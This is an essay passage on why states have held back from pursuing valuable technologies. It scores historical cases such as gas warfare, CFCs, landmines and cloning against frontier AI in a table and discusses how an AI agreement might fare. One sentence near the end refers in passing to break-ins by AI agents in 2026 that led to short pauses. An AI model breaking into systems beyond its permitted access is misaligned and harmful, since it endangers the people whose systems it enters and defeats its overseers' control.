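It is hard to measure how tempting a forgone technology was, because a technology that nobody built has no sales figures. Its benefits may also go to people other than those who decide whether to pursue it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa's retitled review of nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials, says the temptation could have been nearer $10 billion or nearer $1 trillion. When restraint keeps a technology from improving, it also hides how valuable the technology could have become. The value of a weapon depends on who else has it. Gas was worth less to Germany in 1940 than in 1915 because its enemies were ready to retaliate with gas.

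The best available measure of interest in a technology is probably how much people spent or planned to spend on it before they held back. By that standard, interest in human cloning was tiny. Interest in blinding lasers was somewhat greater, since China and the United States had both developed them. Interest in AI is far greater still, with companies planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Some of that money may be wasted, but investors and governments clearly want the technology, so the cases that fit the sceptical hypothesis offer little reassurance about AI.

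### The precedents and AI compared

The table below scores the main cases on the eight claimed differences. A plus means the feature made restraint easier, a minus means it made restraint harder, and ± means the effect was mixed or unclear. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could change many of them. Some hindsight is also unavoidable, because anyone scoring these cases knows how they ended. The last row covers a limit on training models stronger than today's.

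| Case | Economic value | Military advantage | Breadth of use | Clear definition | Verifiability | Number of actors | Public attitude | Degree of deployment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | + | ± | + | − | − | − | + | ± | Most states held back; the Soviet Union and a few others cheated |
| Blinding lasers | + | + | + | + | ± | − | + | + | No known use in war by a member |
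| Human cloning | + | + | + | + | ± | − | + | + | No known case |
| Edited embryos | ± | + | + | + | − | − | + | + | One known breach; companies want to proceed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | + | ± | ± | + | ± | + | ± | + | Held for months, then gave way to rules |
| Nuclear power | ± | + | ± | + | + | + | + | − | Held in some countries |
| Geoengineering | ± | + | + | ± | + | − | + | + | No country has deployed it |
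| COVID-19 challenge trials | ± | + | + | + | + | + | ± | ± | Came too late to speed up the first vaccines |
| CFCs | ± | + | − | + | + | + | + | − | Production almost ended |
| Landmines | + | − | + | + | ± | − | + | − | Most states held back; five left the treaty |
| Gas in battle, 1939–45 | + | ± | + | + | + | + | + | − | Mostly held |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | + | − | + | ± | + | + | + | − | Failed in both world wars |
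| Frontier AI | − | − | − | ± | ± | ± | ± | ± | Untested |

The military advantage column separates the durable cases from the failures better than any other. Restraint has not collapsed in any case with a plus in that column. It failed with submarines, and it is weakening with landmines in the countries that feel most threatened.

Two attempts to restrict firearms in the table by Scharre and Lamberth fit this pattern. In 1523 Henry VIII limited guns to wealthy Englishmen, but when he went to war with France 20 years later he allowed them to any male aged 16 or over. In 1607 Japan's new rulers brought gunsmiths under state control and then ordered very few guns. They had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad. Their policy lasted about 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853, and by then Japan's coastal cannon were more than two centuries old. Both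 governments wanted to control who had guns, but only England had a dangerous neighbour. The threat may not explain the whole difference, because Japan's warriors also prized their swords.

Several other columns differ little between successes and failures. Public aversion was present in nearly every case, including submarine warfare, which outraged Americans in 1915 when a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people. Existing use or stockpiles did not rule out success, since governments removed CFCs that were already in wide use and armies left large stocks of gas unused. Submarine sinkings were easy to verify, but that did not save rules that navies had strong reasons to break. Verification may still be necessary where cheating is easy to hide, as it was with biological weapons.

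A technology's wide range of uses looks like less of an obstacle to restricting it than critics suggest. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century promise not to industrialise, but governments did restrict particular products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets, without restricting chemistry itself. This supports limits on particular uses of AI more than limits on frontier models, because a single model has many uses.

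The number of actors seems to affect how long agreements between rivals last, although it does not separate the cases in the table. The limits on missile defences and medium-range missiles worked while only Washington and Moscow mattered. The United States left the missile-defence treaty because of North Korean and Iranian missiles, and Russia complained that the medium-range treaty did not bind China. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem once a third country was close to the frontier.

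The eight differences also leave out whether people have already seen the harm. Governments had watched soldiers die from gas before they agreed to the stronger ban of 1925. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which had destroyed two cities before governments discussed international control. It warns that future technologies may give no such demonstration. Bombing killed far more people than gas and still became normal, so a disaster does not guarantee restraint. AI Impacts cannot tell whether accidents such as Fukushima turn people against a technology or mostly give existing opponents an example to cite. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 killed no one, though they led to short pauses.

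Economic value is the hardest difference to judge, because no precedent in the table has a minus for it. CFCs come closest, but replacing them cost little relative to the whole economy. The precedents therefore cannot show whether restraint on AI would survive large profits. AI is the only case with a minus for both economic value and military advantage, so a government that agreed to a limit would have to resist its own companies and trust its rivals at the same time.
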